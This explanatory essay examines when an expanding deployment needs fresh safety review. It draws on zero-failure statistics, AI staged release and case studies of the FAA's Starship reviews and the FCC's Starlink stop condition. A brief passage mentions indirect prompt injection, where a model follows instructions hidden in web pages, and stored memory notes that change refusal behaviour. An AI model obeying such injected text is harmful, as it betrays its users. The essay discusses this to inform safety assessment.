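# When a system's deployment expands beyond what was assessed: triggers for further safety review

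## What a baseline safety assessment covers and what it leaves for later

A safety assessment is a study of what harm a system could do and whether that harm is small enough to accept. Companies carry out such studies, and regulators often demand them, before a rocket flies, a reactor starts up, an airliner enters service or a hospital installs new software. Developers of large AI models now do something similar before a release. Every assessment has to specify what it covers, such as the number of launches a year, the group of patients or the version of the software. Many operators plan from the start to go beyond that scope, but they first seek approval for a modest initial stage and leave the larger plan to a later document.

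The arrangement depends on someone noticing that the first stage is over and reassessing the system. Deployments seldom expand in one large step, and after a year without accidents an operator will tend to see the next step as more of the same, sometimes correctly. How far the earlier assessment can still be relied on depends on what has changed.

### The terms, with an example

A hypothetical company has built an AI assistant that answers written questions. Before selling it, the company lets 1,000 testers use it three times each, without web access. A safety team reads every answer from these 3,000 uses, finds no harm, and concludes that the assistant is safe enough for these people under these conditions.

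The team's report is a baseline assessment, which is a safety assessment that covers only one stated configuration, scale and setting of a system. Its assessed limits are the range within which its conclusion holds, here 1,000 testers, text only, no web access and one version of the model. Any move outside those limits is an expansion. The team knows the company already intends to open the assistant to the public and connect it to the web, but it leaves both plans out of the report, a decision called a deferral. A supplement is the document that later assesses web access, building on whatever in the first report still holds.

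A trigger is a stated event or measured value that calls for further review, such as the 1,001st user or the first connection to the web. A company can ignore triggers it writes for itself. If a trigger is binding, the operator may not expand the deployment until the review is done, and someone other than the operator can enforce this.

The team might also set out its reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The format formally entered British nuclear practice in 1965, and other industries later adopted it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite a British Ministry of Defence definition under which the system must be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". They complain that AI researchers use the format mainly to justify a release,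 whereas engineers in other industries maintain the document from the start of development until decommissioning. Some proposals for AI do include an end date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, describes safety cases which argue that the probability of catastrophe is acceptably low during a stated deployment window. Without either an end date or regular revision, the assistant's safety case could remain on file long after the product it describes no longer exists.

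### More use of the same system

If the company lets people use the assistant more without changing it, the old evidence still applies, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

Let p be the probability that a single use causes harm. If uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. For the assistant, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 1 harm in 1,000 uses.

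At one million uses, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 1,000 harms. The test results are compatible with that number, even though the test found no harms and the assistant hasn't changed since. To lower the upper bound to one harm in one million uses, the company would need three million harmless test uses, three times as many as the expansion.

The figure of 1,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such bounds can backfire when people use them in further predictions, and recommends using all the available information about the likely rate. The true number of harms could be zero, or it could be large even if the test found none. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of 3,000 uses would find no harms about 74% of the time, but one million uses would produce about 100.

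A clean test is therefore least informative about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harm should shift the odds between a given harm rate and a rate half as high. For the assistant's 3,000 uses, a clean result cuts the odds in favour of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 2,000 to about 22% of their previous value. For 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 200,000, the odds stay at more than 98% of their previous value, so the team would have learned almost nothing about which of those two rates it faced.

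A team can learn more from a small test by measuring more than pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to each question, since a model may occasionally answer a question it nearly always refuses. The highest of these probabilities rose along a fairly regular curve as the number of questions grew, and the researchers extended the curve beyond their data. They used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful as a warning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release. The experiments also covered growth of only three orders of magnitude, while growth from 3,000 uses to a billion spans more than five.

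These calculations rest on assumptions that the invented test only partly meets. One tester's three questions may closely resemble each other. If each tester's three uses always turned out alike, the team would have 1,000 independent observations instead of 3,000, and the ceiling at one million uses would rise to 3,000 harms. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, however, find that assuming independence is sometimes the cautious choice, and that in some scenarios a run without failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few failures.

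The bound also assumes that the team would have recognised a harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, in how many people and for how long. If bad medical advice hurt somebody two months later, the harm would not appear in the assistant's record. The bound is also weaker for small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the same rule applies within subgroups, so if teenagers accounted for 300 of the 3,000 uses, their bound is only 1 in 100.

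### The same system in a new setting

The calculation also assumes that later uses come from the same population as the tested ones. Public release breaks that assumption even if the model doesn't change.

Suppose the assistant does harm only when asked about drug doses, and then once in every 100 such questions. If 1 in 100 of the testers' questions concerns doses, the overall rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, and the test will probably find none. If 1 in 5 of the public's questions concerns doses, the rate rises to 1 in 500, and one million uses produce about 2,000 harms, twice the supposed ceiling. That ceiling was valid for the testers' mix of questions, but the public asks a different mix. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test questions and later questions come from the same distribution, and they leave shifts between the two for future work.

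Old evidence keeps some value when a system's operating conditions change, but perhaps less than an operator would hope. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven without failure in autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. The example assumes that adverse situations fall from 14% of the total to 9%, and that the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old. Under cautious assumptions about everything else, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. If the assessor already has 200 summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in the safety claim from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds less and less.

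The car in that example moves to an easier setting, whereas an assistant that gains web access moves to a harder one, and it is hard to see how an assessor could justify 90% confidence that the new setting is no worse. Web access also creates routes to harm that did not exist in the test, such as indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in a web page. No number of offline uses can bound how often that will happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that new tools or responsibilities leave earlier findings incomplete.

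Running a system for longer also counts as an expansion, although operators may not think of it as one. If the assistant stores notes from one session to the next, a false or malicious note can influence every later answer. *Context Scaling* (2026) observes that such stored context can change what a model refuses to do after it has passed its safety evaluation, even though its weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same. A rule that requires review only when the company installs a new model would miss this change.

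### A changed system

Retraining, a new model version or a new safety filter produces a system that the testers never used. The new system has zero observed uses, so 3/n gives no bound until someone shows that it behaves like the old one.

Engineers routinely make that argument, and it can be good, but the safety claim then depends heavily on it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a self-driving car that has covered 69 million miles in one city without a fatality and is then updated or moved to a new city. Even with 80% confidence that the car is safer after the change than before, a cautious assessor who wants to claim that it is 100 times safer than human drivers needs significantly more testing.

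In older industries, the operator knows when a design has changed. According to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a conventional safety justification largely holds steady until the next design change or certification cycle. Many AI products, however, run on a model maintained by another company, which may update it without notice. The invented company could therefore exceed its assessed limits without changing anything itself. In practice, expansions also happen together. A public launch may bring a new model, new users and new tools in the same week, and then no part of the 3,000-use record carries over without further argument.

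### Why assessors defer

It is often sensible to leave a foreseeable expansion out of the first assessment. When the team tests the assistant, the engineers may not have decided which websites it will read, or whether it will be able to fill in forms and send messages. If the team guessed at the design, it would have to redo the assessment once the design was settled. Early assessment is especially hard for AI systems because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it.

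Some of the evidence comes only from use. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that any practical testing can establish in advance whether a self-driving car is safe. They would accept deployment when expected safety is acceptable but still uncertain, provided that feedback from the road reduces the uncertainty quickly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a statistical version, in which the operator expands in stages and limits each stage to what failure-free operation so far can support. The corresponding practice in AI is staged release, in which a small group gets the model first and wider groups get it later. If the assistant reached 30,000 harmless uses in the same setting, the upper bound on its rate of harm would fall to 1 in 10,000.

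Review also takes time and money. Jones and colleagues found it prohibitively expensive to check their forecasts against real deployment volumes, which would have meant generating millions to billions of questions. A company would never admit its first tester if it had to finish such work beforehand. But Koopman and Wagner's bargain holds only if somebody acts on the feedback, and the pressures of cost and time that justified the deferral remain when the supplement is due.

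### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger can fail in several places, so the table breaks two hypothetical triggers for the assistant into their parts.

| Part | A company's own rule | A binding condition |
|---|---|---|
| What someone watches | Number of user accounts | Any connection to outside tools |
| Threshold | 100,000 accounts | The first connection |
| Who decides that the assistant has met it | The product manager | An outside regulator |
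| When the review comes | Within 90 days after the expansion | Before the expansion |
| What happens if the company ignores it | Nothing | The regulator suspends the service |

A trigger can catch only the kinds of expansion that someone monitors. A count of accounts shows increased use, a list of tools shows added web access, and neither shows the other change or a new model. Setting the threshold means balancing the risk of stopping harmless growth against the risk of letting dangerous growth through. Deciding whether a change meets the threshold usually begins with a short check called screening, which operators often do themselves, as nuclear plants do under a legal test. If the operator screens a change out, nobody else may ever hear of it.

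Published proposals for AI tend to be more precise about the upper rows of the table than about the last. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a developer that pays a red team to try to defeat its safeguards and converts the results into a running estimate of risk. The developer must respond before the estimate passes a stated level of expected harm, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary. Tracking estimated risk has an advantage over counting users because the estimate can reflect a new method of attack even when neither the model nor its customers have changed. But the developer makes the estimate, decides what it means and carries out the response. The policies state no penalty for a developer who does none of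 this, so the trigger is not binding.

Other schemes use cruder triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they commit to repeating their evaluations after a set increase in training compute or after a fixed period, and it gave one framework 0% on this criterion for specifying neither. Training compute is easy to measure, and tracking it will catch a substantially retrained model, but not the same model given a web browser and a million new users. A fixed period covers every kind of expansion, but the review may come months after the expansion.

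## Starship at Boca Chica: from five launches a year to twenty-five

SpaceX launches Starship, the largest rocket ever built, from a private site at Boca Chica, on the Texas coast near the Mexican border. It needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates commercial space launches. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it, and issuing or modifying a launch licence counts as such a decision. SpaceX is therefore subject to a review trigger set by others. To launch in a way its licence does not allow, it must wait for the FAA to finish a review.

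The two main kinds of NEPA review are the environmental assessment and the environmental impact statement. An assessment is a preliminary study of whether an agency's decision would significantly affect the environment. If it would, the agency must prepare an impact statement, which is a detailed study. If the agency concludes that the effects would not be significant, perhaps because the operator has agreed to measures that reduce them, it can skip the impact statement.

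### The 2022 assessment

The FAA prepared an impact statement for Boca Chica in 2014, when SpaceX planned to launch its smaller Falcon rockets there. SpaceX dropped that plan and around 2019 began testing Starship prototypes at the site. The FAA handled the changes through written re-evaluations, a form of screening that checks whether an earlier review still covers the operator's plans. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment for the SpaceX Starship/Super Heavy Launch Vehicle Program* (2022) lists eight of them between 2014 and 2020. In all eight, the FAA concluded that the changes conformed to the earlier review, although by the end SpaceX was testing a different rocket.

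Full-scale orbital launches were too big a change to pass in this way. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later recounted the review in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Federal Aviation Administration*. In June 2020 an FAA employee wrote that the agency planned a new impact statement, and staff at the federal and Texas wildlife agencies also thought the project needed one. The FAA instead let SpaceX draft an environmental assessment under its supervision. The draft concluded that the launches would have significant effects unless SpaceX took measures to reduce them, and it included about 75 such measures. In June 2022 the FAA accepted that these would be enough.

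The assessment covered up to five launches a year of the full rocket (a Super Heavy booster with Starship on top) and up to five shorter flights by Starship alone. If SpaceX later modified or added operations, the FAA wrote, it "would analyze the environmental impacts of those activities in a tiered environmental document". A tiered assessment is a supplement that summarises what still holds from the earlier review and concentrates on what is new. The 2022 document was designed as a base for such supplements, which is why its title includes the word "programmatic". The FAA deferred assessing some of SpaceX's ideas, such as additional landing sites, because they were not yet developed enough.

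The clause leaves the FAA a good deal of discretion. In a footnote, the agency promised further review if it found that proposed launches fell outside the "scope of impacts" in the assessment. Further review therefore depends on a judgement about effects, and the number of launches is only one input to it. The FAA makes that judgement itself, often in a written re-evaluation and largely from information that SpaceX supplies.

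### The first flight

SpaceX first launched the complete rocket on 20 April 2023. Six days earlier, the FAA had signed a written re-evaluation of new information about the planned ocean landings and a water system for suppressing detonations at the launch pad. The agency concluded that the 2022 data remained "substantially valid" and that no supplement was needed, according to its *Notice of Availability for the Written Re-Evaluation* (2023). The Federal Register published the notice on the day of the flight.

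The rocket exploded in mid-air, but its exhaust had already wrecked the launch pad, which Morris (2023) described in *Fortune* as "almost completely obliterated". U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service staff found large chunks of concrete and metal thousands of feet from the pad and pulverised concrete up to 6.5 miles away, according to an agency statement reproduced in Aerospace America. Debris covered about 385 acres of SpaceX's facility and a neighbouring state park, where a fire burned 3.5 acres. SpaceNews reported that the agency found no dead wildlife, but its staff began documenting the damage only after the highway reopened two days later. Science Friday described a charred quail's nest near the pad.

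The FAA had foreseen part of this. The 2022 assessment mentions that an accident on the pad could cause a fire or an explosion that spreads debris, and it allows up to 300 hours of closures a year to deal with the consequences. It also predicts that the exhaust would heat the air to about 300 °F at the edge of the launch area, and that temperatures would be normal 0.6 miles from the pad. Its section on accidents does not mention that the exhaust might break up the pad during an otherwise ordinary lift-off.

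When the FAA finished the assessment, SpaceX had not decided whether to install a diverter, a metal structure that sends the exhaust sideways, or whether to use deluge, which floods the pad with water during launches. The FAA noted that it might re-evaluate its conclusions once SpaceX had final designs. It considered a water system in its April 2023 re-evaluation but found nothing that required a supplement to the assessment.

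This was the first of five launches permitted that year, so a trigger based on the number of launches would not have prevented the damage. The harm occurred within the assessed limits and came from a part of the system that the assessors had left unsettled. A trigger tied to the pad's final design would have had a better chance of preventing it, if reviewers had then asked whether the concrete could withstand the exhaust.

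The flight did not lead to a supplement either. The FAA required an accident investigation before SpaceX could fly again. For its environmental review, it issued another written re-evaluation in November 2023, which covered a new deluge system, a heat shield between the two stages and a wider search area for effects on cultural sites. SpaceX flew again that month. The lighter procedure was arguably justified because the deluge system was meant to make a repeat less likely, but the system also produced waste water, which SpaceX first discharged under a general Texas permit. According to the FAA's *Executive Summary of the Final Tiered Environmental Assessment for SpaceX Starship/Super Heavy* (2025), federal and state environmental regulators later found that the discharges needed an individual permit, which Texas issued in February 2025. Those regulators, applying a different law, required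 more than the FAA did in its screening.

### Seven later documents

By February 2026, the FAA had added seven documents to the 2022 assessment. The list below follows the background chapter of the most recent one, the *Final Tiered Environmental Assessment for Updates to Airspace Closures* (2026).

| Date | Type | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Written re-evaluation | Ocean landings, water system at the pad |
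| November 2023 | Written re-evaluation | Deluge system, heat shield, area searched for effects on cultural sites |
| March 2024 | Tiered assessment | Starship landings in the Indian Ocean |
| October 2024 | Written re-evaluation | Where the heat shield lands, sonic booms, deluge during landings, Coast Guard safety zones |
| April 2025 | Tiered assessment | 25 launches a year with a more powerful rocket |
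| May 2025 | Tiered assessment | Airspace closures for the ninth flight |
| February 2026 | Tiered assessment | Airspace closures for new trajectories and for Starship landings at Boca Chica |

The April 2025 assessment, which the FAA announced in May, permitted the largest expansion. It covered both increased use of the system and changes to it.

| Annual limit or specification | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
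| Launches of the full rocket | 5 | 25 |
| Flights by Starship alone | 5 | 0 |
| Landings of either stage | 15 | 50 |
| Booster thrust (meganewtons) | 74 | 103 |
| Starship thrust (meganewtons) | 12 | 28.7 |
| Routine road and beach closures (hours) | 500 | 500 |

The trigger worked in one important respect, because SpaceX stayed within the old limit of five launches a year while the review was under way. It launched the full rocket twice in 2023, four times in 2024 and twice in 2025 before the FAA finished the assessment. The FAA's *Notice of Availability of the Final Tiered Environmental Assessment* (2025) records a first draft in July 2024, a revised draft that November and a final version in May 2025, ten months after the first. The revised draft alone drew more than 12,000 comments.

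The supplement's content is less reassuring, because a tiered assessment carries over any earlier analysis that the agency decides not to reopen. The FAA listed accidents among the aspects of the operation that "remain unchanged" and referred readers to the accidents section of its 2022 document, which it had written before the first flight. It also kept its 2022 assumptions about exhaust heat, although the new booster would produce 39% more thrust. It did reconsider failures elsewhere. For example, it consulted the National Marine Fisheries Service again, and the two agencies agreed that certain explosions would probably harm sea turtles.

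Commenters on the 2026 document complained that the FAA had not analysed launch failures sufficiently. The FAA replied that the deluge and fire suppression systems would limit the damage, that the rocket was becoming more reliable, and that NEPA does not require an agency to evaluate worst cases that are not reasonably foreseeable. This is a fair statement of the law, but what counts as foreseeable should change after an accident, and a section carried over from an earlier assessment will not reflect that change unless it is revised.

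The 2026 assessment concerned effects far from the launch site. SpaceX wanted to launch over Florida or south of Cuba, and to bring Starship back to Boca Chica across Mexico and parts of the southern United States. Landings at Boca Chica had been within the assessed limits since 2022, but the FAA had not yet studied the airspace that these return flights would close. The FAA estimated that a daytime launch over Florida could affect up to 400 commercial aircraft, or 8,800 a year, with average delays of about 40 minutes and some as long as two hours. It declined to estimate the economic cost, which it considered too speculative, and concluded that the environmental effects would not be significant.

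### When American law requires a supplement

The rule that the FAA cited in 2022 requires an agency to supplement its review if the applicant makes "substantial" changes that matter for the environment, or if there are "significant new circumstances or information" about the project or its effects. The rule came from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office whose regulations applied to all federal agencies.

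The Supreme Court explained how far the duty goes in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). Opponents of a dam in Oregon argued that new documents on fish and soils required the Army Corps of Engineers to supplement its impact statement. The Court held that an agency must take a serious look at new information but need not reopen its review every time it learns something, since it would then never be able to decide anything. The agency must write a supplement if it still has a major action to take and the information shows that this action would affect the environment significantly in a way it has not already considered. Judges may overturn the agency's conclusion only if it is arbitrary. The Corps had examined the new documents and found them insignificant, and the Court accepted this.

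Further review is required only if some federal action remains, a condition that is easy to overlook. Once a dam is finished, or a licence needs no further approval, an agency may have no occasion to reconsider, however serious the new information. Starship has changed so often that SpaceX has repeatedly needed new FAA approvals, each of which is a federal decision. An operator with a stable design would need them less often.

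In 2023 Congress added a time limit for programmatic reviews. An agency may rely on such a review for five years without re-evaluating it, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise about the significance of the harmful effects. After five years it must first re-evaluate the analysis and the assumptions behind it. If the limit applies to reviews older than the amendment, the five years for Boca Chica end in June 2027. The FAA could still build on the old assessment after that, but it would have to re-evaluate it first.

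Agencies gained more freedom in 2025. In January President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to rescind its regulations, and their removal took effect on 11 April, the month the FAA completed the assessment for 25 launches. Agencies now follow their own procedures, which the FAA set out in a June 2025 order. The five-year limit remains in force because it is part of the statute. *Marsh* probably remains in force too, although the Court in 1989 relied on both the regulations and the purpose of the Act.

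In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway in Utah. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and depth of NEPA reviews, and held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. The FAA cited the decision in 2026 when it left manufacturing and other unlicensed activities around Boca Chica out of the proposal under review and treated their effects as part of existing conditions. The duty to supplement remains, but it is now harder for an outsider who thinks an agency has wrongly screened out a change to win in court.

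### The flight-safety licence

Environmental review is one part of the FAA's decision on a launch. The Permitting Dashboard's *Environmental Assessment (EA)*, a page on the federal website that tracks such reviews, says the agency must also complete safety, risk and financial reviews. The measures SpaceX accepted in the environmental review then become conditions of its licence.

The licence also has its own trigger, set out in the federal launch regulations (14 CFR 450.211). An operator must keep the statements in its application accurate for as long as the licence lasts. It must apply for a modification if it wants to launch in a way the licence does not authorise, or if a statement material to public safety is no longer accurate. Material changes include a different type of vehicle, a different trajectory, a new launch or landing site, and a different type or quantity of hazardous material.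 This list is more concrete than the words "substantial" and "significant". The operator is usually the first to know of a change, so it does the first screening, but it risks breaching its licence if it judges the change wrongly.

The two triggers are linked, because modifying the licence is a federal decision that calls for environmental review. The FAA can withhold the licence if the safety review goes badly, but NEPA only obliges it to study environmental harm and leaves it free to approve the launches anyway. SpaceX has argued in court that the law on commercial launches bars the FAA from refusing a licence on environmental grounds. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia left that question open.

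Neither trigger covers construction. SpaceX began building its launch tower before the FAA had finished the 2022 assessment. The agency said publicly that it had no authority to stop a company from building on private land, and that the tower would not influence its decision. Even if the tower had no influence, SpaceX had already spent money on the outcome it wanted before the FAA finished its review.

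### The lawsuit and the objection about splitting

Environmental groups and a Native American nonprofit organisation sued the FAA in May 2023, less than two weeks after the first flight, arguing that the agency should have prepared an impact statement, the Houston Press reported. On 15 September 2025 the court ruled for the FAA and SpaceX, but only on the challenge to the 2022 assessment. It left pending two further arguments about what the FAA did afterwards, which bear most directly on whether later events required a supplement. The ruling was therefore partial, although the Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the judge had dismissed the lawsuit. The Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Center for Biological Diversity v. Federal Aviation Administration* listed no later ruling as of May 2026.

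The judge relied heavily on *Seven County*. According to ELR's summary of the case (2025), he thought parts of the FAA's analysis "left something to be desired" but found them reasonable enough to stand. He also described the FAA's task narrowly, as comparing a world in which it licensed ten launches a year (five of the full rocket and five of Starship alone) with one in which it did not. The agency did not have to judge the effects of everything SpaceX does at Boca Chica.

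That framing is open to an old objection, that tiering lets an operator split one large project into small ones that each look harmless. Suppose harm counts as significant at 10 units and a project grows in three steps, each adding 4. An agency that compares each step with the one before will find an increase of 4 three times and never prepare an impact statement, although the total is 12.

Some of the history at Boca Chica fits this pattern. The FAA prepared an impact statement for the smaller Falcon rockets but has never prepared one for launches of the full Starship there. When it assessed 25 launches a year, it measured the effects against continued operation at the 2022 limits. It also received far fewer public comments on the 2026 draft (27) than on the 2022 draft (about 17,000), and it cancelled the only public meeting on the 2026 draft because of a government shutdown. The 2026 draft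 had a narrower subject, but the people who objected to it were asking about the whole programme.

People who commented on the 2026 draft demanded a full impact statement for this reason, among others. The FAA answered that a tiered assessment incorporates the earlier findings and examines what would change, and that the new flights would not add significant effects. It also said it is preparing impact statements for Starship launches from two sites in Florida because of the scope of those proposals and their potential to exceed its thresholds.

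The reply is reasonable for the number of launches. The 2025 proposal was for 25 launches a year in total, and the FAA considered other activity at the site together with it, so the error in the example above need not arise. It is also not clear that SpaceX held back a finished plan in 2022, when its launch schedule was still developing. For the second-generation Starlink satellites, by contrast, regulators saw SpaceX's full plan and licensed only part of it, with a stop condition. The reply is weaker when the effects are of different kinds. The FAA assessed the noise of 25 launches in one document and the flight delays they would cause in another, ten months later. By then it had accepted the number of launches, and the remaining question was how to route aircraft around them.

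## Starlink's second generation: a partial licence with a stop condition

SpaceX also runs Starlink, which provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. Because satellites communicate by radio, SpaceX needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, which also examines how an applicant will avoid collisions and dispose of old satellites. SpaceX submitted a plan for the whole second generation of Starlink, and the FCC licensed a quarter of the planned satellites.

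SpaceX applied in May 2020 to launch its second generation of Starlink satellites, and later settled on 29,988 satellites at altitudes of up to 614 km. By October 2022 it had launched more than 3,500 first-generation satellites. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2022), released that December, allowed 7,500 satellites at 525, 530 and 535 km and deferred a decision on the other 22,488.

The quota does not seem to come from a calculation of risk. Quilty Analytics, a research firm quoted in Advanced Television's *Analyst* (2023), wondered whether approving exactly 25% was arbitrary and suggested that the FCC was buying time. The figure may also come from a separate constellation of 7,518 satellites that the FCC had licensed in 2018. SpaceX agreed to include it in the second generation, so the FCC could say that the new grant slightly reduced the number of satellites SpaceX was allowed to launch.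 SpaceX had not yet launched any of the 7,518, so the change did not reduce the number in orbit.

### Why the FCC deferred the rest

The FCC gave orbital debris and space safety as its reasons for the limit. Its rules treat a satellite that can manoeuvre as having no risk of collision. NASA warned against assuming error-free systems or zero risk with a constellation of this size. About 20,000 of the proposed satellites would fly between 328 and 360 km, where spacecraft adjust their orbits on the way to the International Space Station. NASA did not oppose the licence, but it feared losing launch opportunities, both for the station and for planetary missions with short launch windows. The FCC kept all 7,500 satellites above the station and wrote that an incremental approach would let it monitor how SpaceX dealt with NASA's concerns.

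Two of SpaceX's competitors, the satellite internet company Viasat and Amazon's planned Kuiper constellation, also objected, arguing that 468 satellites at 604 and 614 km would exceed the FCC's limit of 0.001 on each satellite's collision risk. The FCC deferred those orbits and did not rule on the argument. At Kuiper's request, it also barred SpaceX from operating above 580 km, because most of Kuiper's satellites would fly just above that height. Competitors gain from delaying SpaceX, but their concerns about the risks of such a large constellation overlapped with NASA's.

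Viasat's broadest argument was that small collision risks add up. SpaceX planned to move a satellite whenever the estimated chance of a collision reached 1 in 100,000, and Viasat pointed out that millions of encounters would fall below that level. If one million encounters each carried a true probability of 1 in 200,000, the expected number of collisions would be five. The FCC declined to add up the risk this way because the probabilities in collision warnings may partly be artefacts of the modelling. That is a reasonable doubt about Viasat's total, but the FCC did not offer its own.

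### How the stop condition works

The quota limits how many satellites SpaceX may launch. The FCC added a second limit, which depends on how many of them fail and how long the failed ones stay in orbit. It measures this in object-years, where one object-year is one failed satellite left in orbit for one year. LeoLabs, which tracks objects in orbit by radar, had proposed the unit.

SpaceX releases its satellites at a low altitude, tests them there and then raises them to their working orbits. If a satellite loses the ability to manoeuvre effectively after SpaceX has started to raise it, the FCC counts this as a disposal failure. Such a satellite can no longer avoid anything in its path, and SpaceX cannot bring it down. For each failure, SpaceX must estimate how many years the satellite will take to fall. It adds up these estimates for every failure so far:

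T = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

Here L₁ is the remaining time in orbit of the first failed satellite, in years, and T is the running total. If T exceeds 100, SpaceX may not deploy more second-generation satellites until it submits a new plan for reducing failures or the risk they pose, and the FCC approves that plan as a change to the licence. SpaceX may keep operating the satellites already in orbit.

Suppose 20 satellites fail and each will take five years to fall. The total is 100 years, and because the condition says "more than 100", SpaceX may continue deploying. A twenty-first such failure would raise the total to 105 years, and deployment would have to stop. SpaceX could have 100 failures without exceeding the limit if each satellite took one year to fall, but only four if each took 25 years. A count of failures alone would ignore this difference, even though a satellite that drifts for 25 years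 has far more chances to hit something.

The FCC's wording leaves some doubt about when a failed satellite's years in orbit count toward the limit of 100 object-years. The FCC described LeoLabs' proposal as a measure of "realized" risk, which suggests counting only the time that failed satellites have already spent in orbit. On that reading, 20 satellites that failed on the same day would not reach the limit until five years later, when they would be falling out of orbit anyway. But the FCC also required projections of remaining lifetime, and it equated the limit with the failure of roughly twenty or more satellites. Both fit better with counting all of a satellite's expected remaining years as soon as it fails, which is also the only reading that gives an early warning.

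SpaceX objected that the measure was new and untested and that its formula rested on arbitrary factors. The FCC agreed that the measure was untested but replied that a deployment on this scale was also untested. Its answer on arbitrariness was weaker, because it did not explain why it drew the line at twenty failures, or about 0.27% of 7,500 satellites.

### What SpaceX reported

SpaceX must report its failures and the running total of object-years to the FCC twice a year. The first second-generation satellite began operating in February 2023, and SpaceX reported two disposal failures that year, according to the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026). If each failed satellite took five years to fall, the two used up 10 of the 100 object-years. SpaceX also screened out 20 satellites in 2023 before raising them to their working orbits. These did not count towards the total because a satellite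 that fails in low-altitude testing falls within days.

SpaceX does not appear to have come near the limit since then. In January 2026 the FCC said the failures were "nowhere close" to stopping deployment, although it did not publish the running total in its decision. SpaceX (2026) filed its next report that July. The covering letter refers to the company's "voluntary commitments", but the licence requires the reports.

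SpaceX's reports also include satellites that it brought down on purpose, which do not count towards the limit. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere* (2026) covers these planned disposals between December 2025 and May 2026, including 84 second-generation satellites.

A near miss does not trigger the stop condition either. Altagrove's *SpaceX 148,696 Starlink collision maneuvers in 6 months ending Nov. 30* reports a fleet of more than 9,000 satellites, so each made about 16 manoeuvres on average. That is below the 35 every six months that SpaceX had planned for, based on 350 per satellite over a lifetime of about five years. The figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because SpaceX now moves a satellite when the chance of collision reaches 1 in a million. SpaceX complained that some other operators publish wrong positions for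 their satellites or none at all, and a count of Starlink failures does not measure that danger.

### The second 7,500 satellites

In October 2024 SpaceX applied to change the satellites' design, orbits and radio frequencies, and asked the FCC to act on the whole constellation. On 9 January 2026 the FCC's Space Bureau, which can decide such cases on the Commission's behalf, approved another 7,500 satellites.

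| | December 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-generation satellites allowed | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| Satellites deferred | 22,488 | 14,988 |
| Planned operating altitudes (km) | 525–535 | 340–365 and 475–485 |
| Object-year limit | 100 | 100 |
| Failure reports | Twice a year | Twice a year |

The Bureau relied mainly on SpaceX's record. It compared two disposal failures in the second generation's first year with six in the first year of SpaceX's reports on the first generation. The FCC admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because SpaceX had been flying first-generation satellites for about two years before those reports began and had already improved them, which makes the newer satellites look better still. But the Bureau did not adjust the counts for the number of satellites in orbit, and two failures are too few to estimate the underlying rate reliably.

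Critics had applied the first generation's failure rate to all 29,988 satellites and predicted that hundreds or thousands would end up dead in orbit. The Bureau noted that they had provided no updated figures, although SpaceX had been operating the second generation for nearly three years.

The record came from satellites of the existing design, but the new permission covers an upgraded design that the FCC acknowledged was "untested on orbit". The Bureau partly addressed this gap by pointing to the lower altitudes, from which a dead satellite falls sooner and so remains a hazard for less time. But altitude is little guide to how often the new design will fail. The stop condition deals with that uncertainty better, because a run of failures would halt deployment before SpaceX had launched all 7,500 satellites.

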